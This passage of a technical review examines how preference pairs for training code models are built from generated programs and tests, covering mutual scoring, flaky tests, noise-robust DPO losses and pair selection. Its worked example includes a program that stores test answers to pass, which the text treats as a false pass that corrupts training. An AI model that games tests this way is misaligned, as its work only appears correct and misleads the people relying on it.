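*CodeDPO* does without a reference solution. For each task, Zhang and colleagues sample 15 programs and, separately, 15 tests from DeepSeek-Coder-V2. They assume that a test is more credible if more programs pass it, and that a program is more likely to be correct if it passes more credible tests. Every program and every test starts with a score of 1. Let *L_ij* be 1 if program *i* passes test *j* and 0 otherwise. Each round updates the program scores *c_i* and the test scores *t_j*:

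$$c_i \leftarrow (1-d)\,c_i + d\sum_j L_{ij}\,t_j, \qquad t_j \leftarrow (1-d)\,t_j + d\sum_i L_{ij}\,c_i$$

The damping factor *d* sets how much of the old score each update replaces. Zhang and colleagues use *d* = 0.85 and ten rounds. Their small example has three programs, three tests and *d* = 0.5:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | pass | pass | fail | 1 | 1.75 | 2.69 |
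| Program 2 | pass | fail | fail | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Program 3 | fail | fail | pass | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the published code, each round updates the tests first. Two programs pass test 1, so its score becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1.5, while tests 2 and 3 stay at 1. Program 1 then gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1.5 + 1) = 1.75, program 2 gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25, and program 3 stays at 1. In the second round the tests rise to 2.25, 1.375 and 1, and program 1 gets 0.5 × 1.75 + 0.5 × (2.25 + 1.375) = 2.69. (The printed formula uses the previous round's scores on both sides, which would give program 1 a score of 2.0 and leave the order unchanged.)

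Programs 2 and 3 each pass one test, so counting passed tests would leave them tied. Mutual scoring ranks program 2 higher because program 1 passes the same test. No other program passes program 3's test, so program 3's score never rises. That is right if program 3 and its test are both mistaken, but wrong if they are the only ones that handle the task properly.

After the last round, a top-ranked program becomes the chosen one and a low-ranked program becomes the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues drop tasks on which the scores are nearly equal. A test that every program passes adds the same amount to every score, so it does little to separate the programs.

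Of three rules for scoring programs, mutual scoring agreed best with their true correctness on HumanEval, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86. Counting passed tests reached 0.77, and requiring a program to pass all the tests reached 0.61. A Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The models trained on the resulting pairs finished in the same order on HumanEval.

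The all-tests rule's low result is expected with this many tests. If each test has a 0.9 probability of being right, independently of the others, all 15 are right only 21% of the time, and a single wrong expected answer rejects every correct program. Zhang and colleagues describe this rule as similar to *PLUM*, but *PLUM* uses only a few tests per question, all generated by GPT-4 and passed by the consistency check. The comparison therefore shows the danger of trusting many unfiltered tests, but it does not show that mutual scoring beats *PLUM*'s filter.

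Mutual scoring also needs enough samples. Its correlation was 0.74 with five programs and five tests per task, and 0.86 with either 15 or 50 of each.

### Choosing both a program and a test

In *DSTC*, the model being trained writes *J* programs and *J* tests for each task. Liu and colleagues run every program on every test and write *r_jk* = 1 if program *j* passes test *k*. They then make four selections:

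1. The chosen program passes the most tests: $j' = \arg\max_j \sum_k r_{jk}$.
2. The chosen test is the one that the fewest programs pass, among those that the chosen program passes: $k' = \arg\min_k \sum_j r_{jk}$ subject to $r_{j'k} = 1$.
3. The rejected test is the one that the most programs pass, provided at least one fails it: $k^\dagger = \arg\max_k \sum_j r_{jk}$ subject to $\sum_j r_{jk} < J$.
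4. The rejected program passes the fewest tests, among those that fail the rejected test: $j^\dagger = \arg\min_j \sum_k r_{jk}$ subject to $r_{jk^\dagger} = 0$.

In the three-by-three example above, program 1 is the chosen program and test 2 is the chosen test, because only program 1 passes it. Test 1, which two programs pass, is the rejected test, and program 3 is the rejected program. If any of these selections is impossible, for instance because every program passes every test, the task yields no DPO pair.

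Each training text consists of a program, a sentence stating that the code should satisfy the following assertions, and a test. The chosen text joins program 1 with test 2, and the rejected text joins program 3 with test 1. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the order reliable even when a test is wrong, because the chosen program passes the test it is paired with and the rejected program fails its own.

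The order is reliable only as a statement about program and test together. The log-probability of the joined text is the sum of two parts:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y, z\mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(z\mid x, y)$$

Here *y* is the program and *z* is the test, with the connecting sentence left out for simplicity. Because the program comes first, its tokens are updated in the same direction as they would be without the test, so DPO still favours the chosen program even if it is wrong. The test changes the weight of the update, because the gap between the two tests counts towards the gap that DPO trains the model to widen.

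Liu and colleagues measured how reliable their pairs were, again using tests written by DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The share of chosen programs that were correct rose from 45.1% under a baseline rule to 51.9% under *DSTC*, and the share of rejected programs that were correct fell from 23.1% to 16.7%. The share of pairs in which a correct program was chosen over a wrong one rose from 26.2% to 36.9%. It follows that most *DSTC* pairs still did not contrast a correct program with a wrong one, since about 15% contained two correct programs and 46% contained two wrong ones. Only about 2% had the order reversed.

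The table shows what each component contributed when StarCoder2-15B-Instruct was trained with DPO. The last column averages all eight scores in the comparison, including three more from BigCodeBench.

| Training | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench, complete | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 62.2% | 75.2% | 60.9% | 45.1% | 47.5% |
| Plain DPO | 70.1% | 62.2% | 76.9% | 62.2% | 46.6% | 47.8% |
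| *DSTC* | 74.4% | 66.5% | 76.4% | 61.9% | 47.5% | 49.2% |
| Without joining program and test | 72.0% | 65.2% | 76.7% | 62.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% |
| Without minimax selection | 71.3% | 62.2% | 75.4% | 61.4% | 46.5% | 48.0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that both components are necessary. The evidence for the selection rule is fairly consistent, since removing it lowered seven of the eight scores. The evidence for joining is weaker, because the model scored higher without it on three benchmarks and the same on a fourth, and the difference on HumanEval is four problems. The selection rules mattered more under KTO, where the plain version lowered the HumanEval score from 72.0% to 62.8% and *DSTC* raised it to 73.8%.

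### When agreement misleads

Both *CodeDPO* and *DSTC* treat agreement between programs and tests as a sign of correctness. The idea comes from *CodeT* (2022), a method for choosing among sampled programs. *CodeT* explicitly assumes that programs and tests are independent samples from the model, and that wrong programs are so diverse that two of them rarely agree by chance. A large group of programs that agree is therefore probably right.

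The assumptions fail when the model tends to misread the task in one particular way. Suppose that three of five rollouts are copies of program C and two are copies of A, and that the model writes four tests:

| Input | Expected answer | Is the test right? | Three copies of C | Two copies of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] | 2 | yes | pass | pass |
| [1,2,3,4] | 3 | no | pass | fail |
| [4,8] | 8 | no | pass | fail |
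| [1,2] | 1.5 | yes | fail | pass |

With *d* = 0.5, mutual scoring gives each copy of C a score of 4 after one round and 14.1 after two, compared with 2.75 and 8.25 for each copy of A. Further rounds push the ratio of C's score to A's towards two to one, so C becomes the chosen program and A the rejected one. *DSTC* builds the same pair, and counting passed tests also ranks C above A. The all-tests rule does best here because no program passes all four tests, so it builds no pair.

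Whether the mistaken group wins depends on how common the misreading is. Let *q* be the share of programs that contain it and *s* the share of tests that do, leaving out tests that every program passes. Over many rounds, mutual scoring favours the group with the larger product of program count and test count, which is also the score *CodeT* uses. The mistaken group therefore wins when *qs* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*), which simplifies to *q* + *s* > 1. In the example, the sum is 0.6 + 0.67 = 1.27, so the mistaken group wins. Sampling more programs and tests does not help, because both shares stay the same.

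Counting passed tests fails under a different condition, *s* > 0.5. Only mutual scoring finds the correct programs when 20% of the programs and 60% of the tests are wrong, and only counting finds them when 70% of the programs and 40% of the tests are wrong. Mutual scoring is therefore better where the model usually solves the task, as a strong model does on HumanEval, but it can be worse on hard tasks, where the correlation of 0.86 may not hold.

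*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) notes that language models tend to produce correlated errors, even across different models, and describes a LiveCodeBench task on which a sampled program and an independently generated specification contained the same mistake. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, warns that generated assertions can agree with faulty programs. *CodeDPO* has an advantage over *PLUM* and *DSTC* here because its prompt for tests contains only the task. The *DSTC* prompt asks for tests after the program, the order that Konstantinou and colleagues found harmful.

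*ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far one can weaken the assumption. It defines a test's discriminative power as the probability that a correct program passes it minus the probability that a wrong one does. A test with negative power is misleading, but a test with a wrong expected answer can still be useful if correct programs pass it more often than wrong ones. To estimate the power without knowing which programs are correct, *ACES* holds out one test, ranks the programs by the remaining tests, and checks whether the programs that pass the held-out test rank higher than those that fail it.

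The method tolerates many misleading tests, but the average power must be positive. For *m* tests, the guarantee requires an average above 2√(ln 2/*m*), which is 0.07 for the roughly 500 tests per problem in the paper's experiments and 0.43 for the 15 in *CodeDPO*. If most of the other tests favour the wrong programs, the estimate changes sign and a good test looks misleading. In the median example, the method would treat the test that expects 1.5 as misleading. No rule that uses only passes and fails can avoid this error, because the same table of results would arise if C were correct and A were wrong. Avoiding it requires outside information, for instance from a trusted solution or a person.

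On HumanEval, the best variant of *ACES* picked a correct program 84.2% of the time, compared with 80.5% for counting passed tests. Sun and colleagues used *ACES* to select programs rather than to build pairs, but its weights could also rank programs for pairs.

### How test quality changes the trained model

A faulty test suite still produces more correctly ordered pairs than reversed ones as long as it is more likely to pass a correct program than a wrong one. Suppose it passes a correct program with probability TPR (the true-pass rate) and a wrong one with probability FPR (the false-pass rate). If developers run it on one program of each kind, it ranks them correctly with probability TPR(1 − FPR) and in reverse with probability FPR(1 − TPR). The difference is TPR − FPR, which doesn't depend on how rare correct programs are.

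Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same boundary for GRPO. In their model, the probability *p* of a wrong program changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) the standard deviation of the reward. If the difference is positive, *p* falls towards zero, and errors in the tests only slow this down. If the difference is negative, *p* rises towards one. In reinforcement-learning runs with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and deliberately corrupted rewards on Python tasks, accuracy rose and fell as the theory predicted.

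An average over many tasks can hide errors on some of them. For the median task, the majority's tests always rank C above A, so training on that task moves the model in the wrong direction even if most other tasks have good test suites. Because the error is the same every time, repeated sampling does not average it out as it would random label errors.

He et al. measured the quality of real test suites for competition problems. Precision is the share of passing programs that are correct, so if a pair's chosen program is drawn at random from those that pass, precision is also the chance that it is correct. Recall is the share of correct programs that pass. For programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the tests in TACO had an average precision of 61% and a recall of 79%. On the hardest problems precision was 18%, so more than four out of five chosen programs would be wrong.

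He and colleagues then built better suites. GPT-4o wrote some inputs directly and also wrote programs to generate large, varied or deliberately awkward inputs. The expected answers came from human solutions, at least two of which had to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Average precision rose to 79% and recall to 92%. With only the inputs GPT-4o wrote directly, recall was the same but precision was 42%. For these problems, missing edge cases did more damage than wrong expected answers, which the human solutions had largely removed.

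They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO twice, changing only the tests. On 105 LiveCodeBench problems, pass@1 was 38.5% before training, 37.0% after training with the TACO tests and 39.4% after training with the new ones. Pass@10 was 56.2%, 57.1% and 64.8%. The differences in pass@1 are small for so few problems, while the new tests' advantage over the TACO tests in pass@10 is about eight problems.

Other reinforcement-learning studies found similar results. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports that more accurate test suites improve training. *ATGen* (2025) trains a test generator against programs whose bugs are designed to evade its tests, and *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) also derives tests from faulty programs. Both report better results when these tests supply the reward. Tests written by a trained model may even replace human-written ones.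 In *Code-A1* (2026), a model averaged 56.75% when trained with such tests and 56.23% when trained with human-written tests.

Better tests do not always produce a much better model. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred generated tests per task. After 400 steps, across five random seeds, models trained with the generated tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on held-out tasks, and the analysis made a lead of more than 0.75 points unlikely. Of the 2,821 programs that the original tests rewarded but that failed the stricter generated tests, about 48% by weight were wrong, and the rest reflected flaws in the test suites.

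These results may differ from those of He and colleagues because the tasks differ. MBPP problems are short, so even a small suite can favor correct programs by a wide margin, whereas a slow or careless solution to a competition problem can pass many ordinary tests. Zhang also found that false passes were as common in the first training steps as later, and that the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, so false passes would also appear in a fixed set of pairs sampled before training. Running 16 programs per task from the starting model on both suites predicted well which tasks would reward wrong programs (Spearman 0.80). Developers could use the same check before building pairs to find the tasks whose tests need repair.

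## What do flaky tests do to the pairs?

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with the code unchanged. In the median example, t5 is flaky because the correct program F once timed out on the test's long list. Since a flaky test rejects correct programs by chance, its errors are easier to remove than those of a test with a wrong expected answer, which rejects the same correct programs every time. This is true only if the training process reruns the test.

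### Causes and rates

The common causes are:

- Timing. A test waits half a second for a result that sometimes takes longer, or a time limit expires on a busy machine.
- Network. A test downloads a page or a software package, and the server does not respond.
- Test order. A test passes only if another test has already run, for instance because the other one creates a file that it needs.
- Randomness. The test or the program draws random numbers without a fixed seed, or depends on the current date.
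- Shared state. Two tests that run at the same time write to the same file or database.

Flaky tests are common in large code bases. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues, 2022), a review of 651 articles, cites reports that about 16% of Google's tests were flaky and that flaky tests caused 13% of failed builds in a study of open-source projects. On GitHub in 2020, one commit in eleven had at least one failed build because of a flaky test. A test can count as flaky even if it very rarely fails, so these figures don't measure the chance that a particular run fails.

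Tests written by AI agents may be less stable than tests written by people. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) searched 179,732 test files from agents and 24,941 from people for code patterns that often cause flakiness. Random values or the system time appeared in 5.2% of the agents' files and 3.1% of the human ones, and file access appeared in 4.6% and 3.5%. Fixed waits were slightly more common in the human files (1.9% against 1.3%), and network calls were rare in both. The overall "candidate rate" was 0.44 for agents (0.41 in a random sample of their files) and 0.30 for people. The paper defines this rate both as a share of tests and as the number of patterns per file, but only the second definition fits the much lower figures for the individual patterns.

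These patterns are warning signs, not observed failures, since there may be a good reason for a test to open a file. Jhanglani and colleagues planned to run a sample of the suspicious tests 100 times each, but they report no results from such runs. The parser recognised assertions in 16% of the agents' files and 7% of the human ones, so the agents' files may simply contain more test code.

On a curated benchmark, actual instability was much rarer. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, re-ran 1,929 archived evaluations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code. Each evaluation grades one fixed patch (a set of code changes) on a bug from a real repository. They graded every patch three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor. Only two of the 1,929 verdicts varied across the three four-processor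 runs, both on the same task. Only those two changed when processing power was short.

Far more verdicts, 23 (1.19%), differed from the archive in all six reruns. Nine came from tests that fetch a web address, which the isolated rerun could not reach, and seven followed a revision of the list of required tests. The other seven differences, all on one task, disappeared on a second machine, and Ding and colleagues could not establish why. Rebuilding the software environments changed 16 verdicts (0.83%). A verdict can therefore be repeatable on one machine but change on another. The evaluations cover only three repositories, so freshly generated tests could be much less stable.

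### Which pairs a chance failure spoils

Suppose that each of *n* tests fails a correct program by chance with probability *f*, independently of the others. Under all-or-nothing grading, the program fails the suite with probability

$$F = 1-(1-f)^n$$

If each test independently fails a correct program 1% of the time, the chance *F* that the program fails at least one test is 5% with five tests, 18% with 20, and 63% with 100. Adding tests helps catch wrong programs, but it also gives a correct program more chances to fail.

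Flaky tests can make a correct program fail, but they rarely make a wrong one pass. Program C, for example, fails t3 on every run, so it fails overall even when it passes t5 by chance. If a group contains *c* correct programs and *w* wrong ones that always fail, the expected number of sound pairs is *cw*(1 − *F*), and the expected number of pairs with two correct programs is *c*(*c* − 1)*F*(1 − *F*). The table shows both for eight rollouts and an *F* of 18%.

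| Correct programs | Wrong programs | Correct over wrong | Correct over correct | Share with two correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9.8 | 0.3 | 3% |
| 4 | 4 | 13.1 | 1.8 | 12% |
| 7 | 1 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 52% |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 8.3 | 100% |

These flaky tests do most of their damage on easy tasks. A task that the model always solves yields no pairs when tests are reliable, but with these tests it yields at least one pair 80% of the time. Every such pair ranks one correct program above another.

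Such pairs may make the model less likely overall to write correct programs, much as pairs of two refusals made the model refuse less often in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. Grading by pass rate does not remove these pairs, because A still ranks above F.

A pair is reversed only when a correct program fails by chance and the chosen program is a false pass, as in B over F. Chance can also produce a useful pair. If B, which stores the test answers, failed by chance while A passed, the result would be A over B. When correct programs and false passes are equally likely to fail by chance, the two kinds of pair are equally common and their effects roughly cancel. Timeouts, however, favour B over F, because B usually runs faster than a program that sorts the list.

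### Why stored results are worse than fresh ones

In online training, the test suite runs again each time the model writes a program. If a correct program passes 82% of the time, its average reward stays far above that of a program that always fails, and other results soon follow an unlucky failure.

Developers who build a fixed set of pairs usually run each program once and store the result. If F timed out on that run, the pair A over F appears in every epoch and keeps training the model on incidental differences, such as variable names. Drawing new pairs in each epoch, as Gee and colleagues did, matches F with different programs but doesn't change its label. Some of this noise still averages out across tasks, because the program with F's variable names may be the one that passes in another task's pair, but preferences about features found in only one task don't average out this way.

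### How much random error training tolerates

Two studies have added random errors to test results during reinforcement learning. Neither used preference pairs.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models with GRPO on 374 MBPP problems, each with three tests. The model produced 16 rollouts per problem, and each rollout's reward was the share of tests it passed. They flipped results in four patterns, turning passes into fails and fails into passes, then evaluated the models on 90 other problems using the true results. The table gives Qwen3 8B's best average share of tests passed at a flip probability of 10%. The model scored 0.487 before training.

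| What flips together | Training runs | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 4 | 0.900 |
| All results in the group | 6 | 0.891 |
| One test's results for all rollouts in the group | 2 | 0.893 |
| All results of one rollout | 2 | 0.864 |
| One result of one rollout | 2 | 0.854 |

The study examined whole-group flips most thoroughly, averaging the scores at two fixed points late in training. With 20% of groups flipped, the model scored 0.6 points lower than with clean training (95% confidence interval from 2.9 below to 1.8 above), so a loss of nearly three points is possible. With 30% flipped it scored 2.0 points lower (from 4.2 below to 0.2 above), and with 40% it scored 8.4 points lower (from 13.1 to 3.8 below). The intervals reflect only differences between training runs on the same 90 problems, so a different set of problems could add uncertainty.

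Whole-group flips do little harm because they preserve the comparison inside the group. Flipping a group changes each reward *r* into 1 − *r*, which reverses the sign of every GRPO score and leaves its size unchanged. If a flip has probability *p*, a rollout with the correct score *A* receives on average

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

The average update points in the right direction as long as *p* is below one half, though this result leaves out GRPO's clipping. Flipping individual rollouts or results instead scrambles the order within the group.

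Flaky tests usually resemble the more damaging patterns, since they can affect one answer in a group and not another, as when F timed out and A did not. The size of the loss is uncertain because each pattern was run only twice, but a second model, GLM4 9B, also did worse with these patterns (0.866 and 0.875) than with whole-group flips (0.900). The experiment was harsher than ordinary flakiness in that it also turned fails into passes. However, the noise never affected the reward's penalty for answers without a code block, which made the experiment milder. The untrained model often ran out of space before finishing an answer, so that penalty may have produced some of the improvement by teaching it to finish.

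The larger limitation for preference pairs is that Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time training returned to a problem, so they did not test the persistent errors that a stored dataset contains. If every test outcome in a group were flipped before developers built pairs from it, each pair of a correct and an incorrect program would have the incorrect one marked as preferred throughout training.

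As described in the previous section, Rad and colleagues derived that GRPO learns as long as *J*, the true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate, is above zero. Flaky tests that only reject correct programs cannot push *J* below zero, because the false-pass rate is then zero and *J* equals 1 − *F*, or 0.82 in the example with 20 tests. *J* falls to zero only if there are also many false passes.

The experiments flipped the results of individual rollouts, and each setting was averaged over five runs. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

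| False-pass rate | False-fail rate | *J* | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

At a *J* of 0.7, the model lost more than a quarter of the gain from clean training. Whole-group flips at 15%, which give the same *J*, reduced Qwen3 8B's gain of about 40 points by only half a point. The tasks, models and rewards differ, but the contrast fits the finding that errors within a group do more damage.

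According to the theory, noise above the threshold only slows learning, so halving *J* roughly doubles the number of steps needed. Rad and colleagues stopped after two epochs, with the noisy runs still behind, so their experiments do not confirm that those runs would have caught up. Training on pairs is also usually brief, so a model that learns more slowly ends up worse.

At the same *J* of 0.3, false fails did less harm than false passes, which is encouraging if flaky tests mostly cause false fails. One possible reason is that the GRPO formula in the previous section divides *J* by the standard deviation of the rewards. While the model solves only 13% of the problems, this deviation is about 0.19 with false fails alone and 0.44 with false passes alone, so learning should start more than twice as fast with false fails. DPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage may be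 different for pairs.

### Running the tests again

The simplest remedy is to repeat the run. If developers accept a program that passes the suite in any of *r* independent runs, they reject a correct program with probability *F*^*r*. For the suite of 20 tests, this probability is 18% with one run, 3.3% with two and 0.6% with three. A majority vote over three runs still rejects 8.7% of correct programs. Repeating only the tests that failed works better and takes less time. After one repeat, a correct program is rejected only if the same test fails twice, which happens to 0.2% of correct programs.

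Rerunning tests adds little work for pairs, because the chosen program has already passed. Developers can select the pairs first and then rerun only the rejected programs. In the median example, F passes on a second run, and six of the task's nine pairs are then sound, compared with three of eight before.

Accepting a program that passes any one of several runs assumes that inconsistent results come from the test rather than the program. Rasheed and colleagues cite a survey of Mozilla developers in which faults in the code under test caused some of the flaky tests. A program that works on only half its runs has an 87.5% chance of passing at least one of three. Ding and colleagues found that a patch rejected in the official evaluation passed one of nine runs. They suspect flakiness but did not isolate the cause.

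Rerunning tests on one machine also misses problems with that machine. All 23 disagreements with the Darwin Gödel Machine archive persisted through six reruns, so looking for unstable verdicts would have found none of them. For programs close to a time limit, better timing conditions may help more than extra runs. Chambon and colleagues moved timing from the training machines to a separate service that isolates each execution. With their averaging method, a program's speed ranking then shifted by about 3 percentile points between measurements, compared with 41 points for reruns on the training machines.

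### Quarantining unstable tests

Developers can also remove unstable tests before they grade any rollouts. They run a trusted solution *N* times and set aside every test that fails at least once. A test that fails 1% of the time will be caught with probability 1 − 0.99^*N*, which is 63% after 100 runs and 95% after 300. For 3,000 tasks, 300 runs each would take 900,000 executions, while grading eight rollouts per task takes 24,000. Twenty runs catch 88% of the tests that fail 10% of the time, so a short screen removes most of the tests that fail often and leaves the rest for reruns.

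A trusted solution exposes only the instability it triggers. If it sorts quickly, it may never approach the time limit on t5. Quarantining tests also weakens the suite. In the median example, removing t5 does no harm because C, D and E each fail another test, but removing t3 would let C pass.

Screening can let flaky tasks through if the rule is too lenient. Ding and colleagues recommend running the reference solution a set number of times and excluding tasks that prove flaky. They also cite a training pipeline from the company Prime Intellect that retries a failed reference solution up to ten times. Retrying keeps good tasks that fail by chance, but a suite that fails the reference solution 70% of the time still has a 97% chance of passing it at least once in ten attempts.

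### Correcting the loss

Another approach leaves the errors in the dataset and changes the DPO loss. It comes from work on general preference data, where wrong labels are common. *ROPO* (2024) cites estimates that 20–40% of preferences are noisy, and an earlier finding that a 10% increase in the noise rate could cut DPO's win rate by 30%. Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* describes how performance on new data declines as the noise rate rises, when a model is trained on a fixed dataset for a limited number of steps.

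Conservative DPO (cDPO) applies label smoothing, which treats each label as probably but not certainly right. Let *L*(*w*, *l*) be the ordinary DPO loss for a pair, *L*(*l*, *w*) the loss with the two programs swapped, and ε the assumed probability that the recorded order is wrong. The cDPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l)+\varepsilon\,L(l,w)$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that this loss is biased, since its average over random flips differs from the DPO loss on clean labels. Their robust version, rDPO, subtracts the swapped loss and rescales the result:

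$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l)-\varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If a fraction ε of the pairs are reversed at random, the errors cancel on average and leave exactly the clean DPO loss. The weight on each pair's update shows most clearly how the three losses differ. As before, *u* is the gap between the two implied rewards.

| Loss | Weight | At the start, ε = 0.1 | As *u* grows, ε = 0.1 |
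|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−*u*) | 0.5 | approaches 0 |
| cDPO | σ(−*u*) − ε | 0.4 | reaches 0 at *u* = 2.2, then turns negative |
| rDPO | σ(−*u*) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 0.625 | approaches 0.125 |

cDPO stops widening the gap once the model is 90% confident in the recorded order. rDPO pushes harder throughout, relying on the correct pairs to outweigh the reversed ones. In the theoretical analysis, it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO on clean labels, which is 1.6 times as much at a noise rate of 10% and 25 times at 40%.

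Chowdhury and colleagues found that rDPO did better than ordinary DPO in two tests, while cDPO, which uses label smoothing, did worse. The first test used film reviews with 40% of the preferences reversed at random. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained on clean data also reached 0.99. The second test used a dialogue dataset with ε set to 0.1, and Llama-2-7B's win rate improved by 51.2% with rDPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with cDPO.

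These experiments did not use code. Both losses assume that every pair has a true order and that chance reverses that order at the same known rate for every pair, and flaky tests break both assumptions. In the pair that ranks A over F, both programs are correct, so there is no true order to recover. On this pair, rDPO would at first push against F harder than ordinary DPO does, and its push would never fade to zero. cDPO would limit the damage. The error rate also varies with the task and with a program's running time, so a single ε cannot describe it.

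The two reinforcement-learning studies did not test these losses, reruns or quarantine on pairs built from code tests either. The case for reruns therefore rests on arithmetic, but it is strong when failures are independent, because rerunning the rejected program can remove a spoiled pair, while training with a corrected loss still uses it.

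## Which of the available pairs are worth training on?

A task with ten passing and ten failing rollouts offers 100 possible pairs, and developers rarely want all of them. Their selection rule determines which mistakes the model trains on and how often mislabeled pairs end up in the training data. The table applies four common rules to the six median programs. A pair counts as sound if its chosen program is correct and its rejected program is wrong.

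| Rule | Pairs it allows | Sound pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random pass against random fail | A or B over C, D, E or F | 3 of 8 |
| Best against worst pass rate | A or B over E | 1 of 2 |
| Pass against near miss | A or B over C or F | 1 of 4 |
| Pass against a failure that runs | A or B over C, D or F | 2 of 6 |

Near misses look worst here because F, the correct program that timed out, failed only one test. Once F passes on a rerun, two thirds of the pairs are sound under every rule. In the other third, the chosen program is B, which stores the test answers, and no rule about the rejected program can remove those pairs.

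The number of sound pairs also doesn't measure how much the model learns from each one. Training on A over E may teach it to close a bracket, while training on A over C teaches it that even-length lists need separate treatment.

### Failures that do not run

In *PLUM*, Zhang and colleagues form pairs only after removing programs that have syntax errors or fail to execute. This would exclude E in the median task. They also tested the opposite choice, keeping the same chosen programs but using only code that does not run as the rejected side. This did worse than their normal method in most cases, and some models ended up below their starting score.

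A model probably learns little from pairs whose rejected program does not run. An instruction-tuned model already writes mostly valid Python, and learning to avoid syntax errors does not help it choose an algorithm. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the result to noise in the preference signal, which seems odd, since a program that does not run is about as certain a failure as a test can find. The experiment replaced ordinary failures with broken programs, so it leaves open whether a few broken programs among many ordinary failures would do any harm.

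### How many rollouts and how many pairs

Zhang and colleagues sample 20 rollouts per task, a number they chose after preliminary experiments that they do not report. For the Evol-Instruct tasks, whose instructions are less clear, they sample 50. For DPO, they discard surplus rollouts from the larger of the passing and failing groups and pair the rest at random, so a task with 15 passes and five fails would give about five pairs.

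The *PLUM* rule is a compromise between using one pair per task, as Miao and colleagues do, and using every possible pair. With 20 rollouts per task, using every pair yields 100 pairs for a task with ten passes and 19 for a task with one pass. The *PLUM* rule yields about ten and one. Both rules give more weight to tasks of medium difficulty, whereas using one pair per task gives equal weight to every task that has a pair.

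More sampling does not make every task useful. Zhang and colleagues also built training data from CodeContests, where they had to sample more to collect as many passes and fails as they had from the easier OSS-Instruct tasks. DPO on the CodeContests data left MagiCoder-S-DS at 72.0% on average over HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions, compared with 71.9% before training and 73.4% after DPO on the OSS-Instruct data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the intricate edge cases of competition problems overwhelm the model. Another possible cause is that a pass found only after many attempts is more likely to be a false pass.

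### Pairs made by repairing a program

Developers can also produce a near miss deliberately by repairing a failing program until it passes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment*, call their version of this Target-DPO. GPT-4o writes a task, a program and tests. If the program fails, the researchers collect the error messages and have the program revised, up to five times. The version that passes becomes the chosen program, and a randomly selected earlier version becomes the rejected one.

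Repairs often change things that do not matter, so the researchers filtered their 104,000 examples. They removed pairs that differed only in comments, pairs whose programs had the same structure, and pairs in which the repair changed more than 20 lines of the rejected program. They then used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining pairs had a real logical difference. This left 59,000 pairs.

The method also changes the DPO loss. It compares the two programs line by line and marks the lines of the rejected program that are missing from the chosen one. If *D*⁻ is the set of tokens in those lines, the log-ratio of the rejected program becomes

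$$h'(y_l)=\sum_{k\,:\,y_{l,k}\in D^-}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,k}\mid x,y_{l,<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,k}\mid x,y_{l,<k})}$$

The chosen program's log-ratio still covers all its tokens. For the pair A over C, training lowers the probability of only C's last line, `return s[m]`, but raises the probability of all of A, including the lines it shares with C. The supervised term also raises the probability of all of A.

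The marking doesn't capture faults caused by missing code. Suppose the repair keeps every line of C and inserts a check for even length above the last one. All of C's lines then also appear in the chosen program, so *D*⁻ is empty and the rejected program contributes nothing, because it has no marked tokens to push down.

The table averages seven benchmark scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a base model without instruction tuning.

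| Training on the repair pairs | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 52.1% |
| Ordinary DPO | 49.3% |
| Imitating the chosen programs | 63.2% |
| Target-DPO | 64.4% |
| Target-DPO with the supervised term | 65.3% |

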